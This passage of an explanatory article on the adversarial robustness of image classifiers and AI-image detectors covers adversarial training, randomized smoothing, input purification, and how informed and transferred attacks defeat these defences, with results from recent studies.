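In the 10,000-pixel detector, a faint pattern gives the average AI-generated picture a raw score of +1, and changing each pixel by 0.02 lowers the score to −1. Adversarial training computes the penalty at −1, where it is 1.31, instead of at +1, where it is 0.31. Larger weights would lower the attacked score further, and the penalty is smallest when the weights are 0, so the detector learns to ignore the pattern.

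Suppose the detector can also measure a sturdy cue, which the attacker can't alter but is right for only 90% of pictures. With ordinary training, the detector follows the pattern and is nearly always right on unaltered pictures and nearly always wrong on attacked ones. With adversarial training, it follows the sturdy cue and is right 90% of the time on both. Elimadi's toy networks made the same trade-off when they dropped their weak features, which also reduced their superposition.

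### What hardening costs

A ten-step search makes each training update take about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10, was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Some methods save computation by searching with a single step, but training can then collapse, meaning that the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks while still withstanding the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and the networks classified 50.5% of attacked pictures correctly. A multi-step method did better but needed several times as much computation.

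Networks hardened in this way also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 hardened networks in four settings, which differed in the picture collection or the type of budget. Hardened networks were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate ordinary network of any design, depending on the setting. Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary networks have better designs. The average gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points for the hardened networks where Bunzel could find the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture.

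The second comparison is a better measure of how much hardening itself reduces accuracy. It is still approximate, because the ordinary accuracies came from published figures rather than new tests under the same conditions. For some ImageNet networks, Bunzel also used results from an older training recipe when a better one was available, which makes the reduction look smaller.

### The best results so far

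RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened classifiers with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that researchers find. The table shows the leading results, with the ImageNet figures taken from Bunzel.

| Picture collection | Largest change per value | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
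| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard correctly classifies 94.8% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. Hardening has improved a great deal since 2018, when an influential hardened network reached 44.0% under attack. Progress on the leaderboard has stalled since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel found no newer model on the leaderboard. Unsubmitted networks may do better.

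The ImageNet figure is less certain than the other two because it comes from AutoAttack alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 60.1% for another hardened network, but on a random sample of 1,000 pictures. The margin of error for that sample is about three points, so it can't show which network is better.

Combining a hardened network with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, which does this, correctly classifies 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.7% of attacked ones. A hardened network with the same architecture as the one in MixedNUTS, trained with the same number of synthetic pictures, scores 93.3% and 70.7% on its own.

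Larger networks and more data would probably bring only slow gains. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million pictures and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. They allowed B and E to depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures were. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. Even with unlimited data of the best quality, reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their best network used.

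In a small test, people also scored about 90% on pictures altered by AutoAttack. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that their original labels no longer fitted. A network that scored 100% would therefore have to ignore changes that people can see, which is the excessive insensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

### Voting over noisy copies

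Measuring a classifier's accuracy under attack shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

The noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common verdict, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change shorter than the certified radius,

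R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

can alter the majority verdict. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With s = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original. Changing the original moves the whole cloud, and the majority verdict changes only when half of the cloud lies across the boundary. The easiest boundary for an attacker to cross is a flat one at right angles to the change. If 10% of the cloud is beyond such a boundary, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations from it, which is 0.64 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the boundary has any other shape but the same 10% of the cloud beyond it, the attacker has to move the original at least as far.

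The guarantee holds against every method of attack, including ones not yet invented, and against attackers who know all the weights. But it covers only changes shorter than R, and R is small for a large picture. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, alters each value by less than half of one brightness level. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, nearly ten times the radius. Cropping or rotating a picture usually changes it by far more.

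The guarantee also applies to wrong verdicts. If the detector accepts an AI-generated picture as real, and does the same for 90% of the noisy copies, the guarantee protects that error as strongly as it would protect a correct verdict.

Nobody knows p₁ exactly. If 100 noisy copies all get the same verdict, we can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 for a detector with two verdicts. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.23, so using ten times the computation less than doubles the radius. Increasing s can also enlarge the radius, but more noise hides more of the detail the classifier needs.

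Smoothing doesn't make every classifier safer. For the average AI-generated picture, the 10,000-pixel detector flags 97.7% of noisy copies when s is 0.5, so the radius is 1.0. The detector's flat boundary was already 1.0 away, and smoothing doesn't change that distance because the noise cancels out in the vote. Smoothing helps when the boundary is irregular and comes close to the picture in only a few directions, because most of the noisy copies land on the correct side.

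### Cleaning the input

Purification is meant to remove an attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. In a July 2026 study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. The simplest replaced each pixel with the average of the 5 by 5 block around it. Another compressed the picture heavily as a JPEG file, and a third added slight noise to the picture and then blurred it.

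The other five used diffusion models, image generators that remove noise step by step. A typical diffusion purifier adds noise to the picture to mask the attacker's small changes, and then the generator removes the noise. Ideally, the generator restores only what belongs in a natural picture. Wang and colleagues found that purifiers rarely restored the original. In many places, the purifiers smoothed the picture in a consistent direction whatever the attacker had done, and the diffusion purifiers noticeably altered even unattacked pictures.

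Purification does not require retraining the classifier, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. The study used 500 pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. After purification, ResNet-50 still classified 87.0% to 97.8% of them correctly, depending on the purifier.

### Tests by informed attackers

An attack designed for the classifier alone succeeded only 16.5% of the time on average against the eight purifiers. But an attacker who expects a purifier can include one when building the attack. The informed attack in this study followed the gradient through a purifier and the classifier together, which favours changes that survive cleaning. It averaged the gradient over several runs because the purifier's noise was random. The table compares the two attacks on five of the purifiers, with a budget of 4/255.

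| Purifier | Correct on unaltered pictures | Fooled by attack on classifier alone | Fooled by informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

By the first test SSNI is one of the best purifiers, and by the second it is one of the worst.

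Even an informed attack can be too weak to test a defence properly. An older method computes the gradient as if the purifier returned the picture unchanged. That assumption is nearly true of a simple averaging filter, which the method fooled 77.6% of the time, but far from true of the diffusion purifier DiffPure, which it fooled only 15.8% of the time. A developer who relied on that test would have badly overestimated DiffPure's protection.

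The RobustBench leaderboard contains similar cases. Researchers can submit attacks designed for particular defences, and these attacks have reversed the apparent gains from several additions to hardened networks. One addition, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Another is a block of layers based on differential equations. The table shows accuracy under attack.

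| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Differential-equation block (CIFAR-10) | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

In all four cases, the stronger attack brought accuracy below that of the original network, which shows that the reported improvements came from the choice of attack. The smallest differences aren't evidence that the additions did harm, because the original networks might also do worse against attacks designed for them. The best ImageNet result in the earlier table also uses MeanSparse, so a stronger attack may lower it too.

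The stronger test of the differential-equation block included attacks transferred from the network it was built on. When a transferred attack causes errors that a direct attack doesn't, the defence has probably made its own gradient less useful to attackers without moving the decision boundary much farther from the inputs.

### One attack on eight purifiers

The informed attacker in Wang and colleagues' study didn't know which purifier the target used. The researchers built every attack through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method called DDIM, and had no contact with the targets. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on average against the eight purifiers, or 80.4% if the average includes ResNet-50 with no purifier.

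The protocol was meant to count only pictures that every system had classified correctly beforehand, but purification alone caused errors on some of them. These errors make little difference, because even if all of them persisted under attack, the attack would still have flipped about 78% of the remaining correct classifications.

Simple damage to the pictures doesn't explain the result either. With a budget of 16/255, the attack still succeeded about 81% of the time across the eight purifiers when it had to produce a particular wrong label. The best attack between ordinary classifiers had a comparable rate of 11.7%.

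A more important limit is that every purifier passed its output to the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had its weights. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. When they built the attack through the averaging filter, it fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, even with the same classifier. The choice of surrogate purifier therefore matters, but the attack may still depend on the shared classifier. With the same budget, attacks on ResNet-50 rarely fooled other ordinary networks. Using a classifier unknown to the attacker after each purifier might therefore reduce the 79.5% considerably, but the study didn't test this.

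The result therefore applies most directly to a company that puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier. Choosing at random among several purifiers would give the company little protection, because one altered picture would often get past all of them.

### Weaknesses shared by hardened classifiers

Wang and colleagues argue that hardened classifiers share weaknesses too. They compared four hardened networks of different architectures, using a budget of 4/255. The maps of which pixel values each network was sensitive to resembled one another, unlike those of ordinary networks, and concentrated on the objects in the pictures. Hardened networks no longer use most fragile patterns, so they have fewer patterns left to rely on, which may be why they rely on similar ones.

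Whether attacks transfer better between hardened networks depends on the attack. The table shows average success rates on networks other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Between ordinary networks | Between hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multi-step attack | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| OPS, designed to transfer | 14.3% | 5.9% |

The simple attack transferred about twice as often between hardened networks as between ordinary ones, but OPS transferred less than half as often. The comparison is slightly uneven because the ordinary figures use only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while the hardened figures average over all four networks. With only the hardened ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates are 4.5% and 4.3%.

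The case for shared weakness is stronger if we compare each transferred attack with a direct attack on the same target. With white-box access, the simple attack fooled hardened networks only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Transferred attacks against these networks succeeded about 18% as often as direct ones. The figure is about 3% for ordinary networks, which direct attacks fool almost every time. So a hardened network has far fewer weaknesses, but shares a larger proportion of them with other hardened networks. Someone who runs a detector cares mainly about how many attacked pictures get through, and hardening at most doubled that very low rate.

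The same pattern appeared in systems that answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed the image encoder. Attacks built on an ordinary encoder fooled systems with hardened encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks transferred between three hardened encoders succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, not far below the 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks.

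### When the data change

Hardening can also fail to carry over to new data. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five deepfake detectors on the face collection FaceForensics++, then tested them on it and on Celeb-DF-V2, which was made with a different face-swapping method. In the most varied version of the training, they altered a fifth of the pictures with three attack methods, using all five detectors as surrogates. The budget was 9/255. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the detectors misclassified.

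| Test pictures | Surrogate | Ordinary training | Varied adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | Same architecture | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| Same collection | Other architectures | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| New collection | Same architecture | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| New collection | Other architectures | 55.8% | 57.0% |

The training prevented most errors on familiar data but none on new data. Yet the hardened detectors were slightly better at ranking unaltered fakes above real pictures in the new data, where their AUROC rose from 79.8% to 82.9%. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the traces that attacks leave in one kind of data.

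The increases of one to four points are weaker evidence that hardening did harm, because the rates include pictures that a detector would have misclassified anyway, and the detectors made many ordinary errors on the new collection. The paper's other measure, the average relative reduction in successful attacks, even shows a small improvement in the last row.

The low rates on familiar data also depend on how the attacks were made. Serrano and colleagues built all the test attacks on the original detectors, before hardening. They also prepared the attacked training pictures in advance instead of updating them as the weights changed. The 5.2% therefore shows resistance to attacks much like those in the training data, and an attacker with the hardened detector's weights would probably do better. When the researchers left one of the three attacks out of the training, that attack succeeded 30%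 to 36% of the time on the same collection and architecture, compared with an average of 1.1% when all three were included.

Training on more varied attacks did help against attacks built on other detectors. When a detector was trained on one multi-step attack, built only on a detector of the same architecture, attacks built on other architectures still succeeded 34.2% of the time. Building the training attacks on all five detectors lowered that rate to 14.4%.

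### Hardening each detector or making them differ

The organisers of the photography competition could harden both detectors in the same way, or train two ordinary detectors to be as different as possible. The evidence for the two strategies comes from separate studies, so comparing them depends partly on reasoning about what the attacker knows.

Suppose the organisers have two ordinary 10,000-pixel detectors and flag a picture if either one does. Their weights have the same sign at half of the pixels and opposite signs at the other half, so the gradients are at right angles. Both give an AI-generated picture a raw score of +1. An attack built on one detector has no effect on the other, however large the change, so making the detectors differ stops an attacker who has only one. But an attacker who has both can lower both scores by using the pixels where the signs agree and making changes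 elsewhere that cancel out. This takes a change of 0.02 per pixel to bring both scores down to 0, only twice the 0.01 needed for one detector alone.

Hardening detectors also limits an attacker who knows everything about them. A picture has to fool every detector to pass, so no attack can fool the whole group more often than the best attack fools its most robust member. If that member resists the best attack on 70% of pictures, at most 30% can pass. For two unhardened detectors, the limit is close to 100%.

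Neither strategy is clearly better against an attacker who knows only one detector. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary networks with different architectures resisted the simple transferred attack better, while hardened networks resisted OPS better. Differences between ordinary detectors also protect less when the attacker can make many attempts. When Mamede and colleagues tried every altered copy from dissimilar surrogates, at least one copy got past the target detector for 64.5% of the fakes.

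Hardening is therefore the safer basis for a defence if an attacker could obtain the detectors or good copies of them, provided that the competition's pictures resemble the training data. If they don't, Serrano and colleagues' results suggest that hardening may achieve little, and it would still cause extra errors on entries that nobody has attacked. If the organisers can keep at least one detector secret, using a variety of detectors has fewer drawbacks and can also reduce ordinary errors.

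The two strategies can be combined. None of seven attacks transferred between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a hardened one more than 6.4% of the time in either direction, with perturbations of up to 4/255. An attacker with access to both networks would still have to defeat the hardened one. Wang and colleagues recommend going further and training hardened models to have different sensitivities, but they didn't test how much resistance this would take away from each model.
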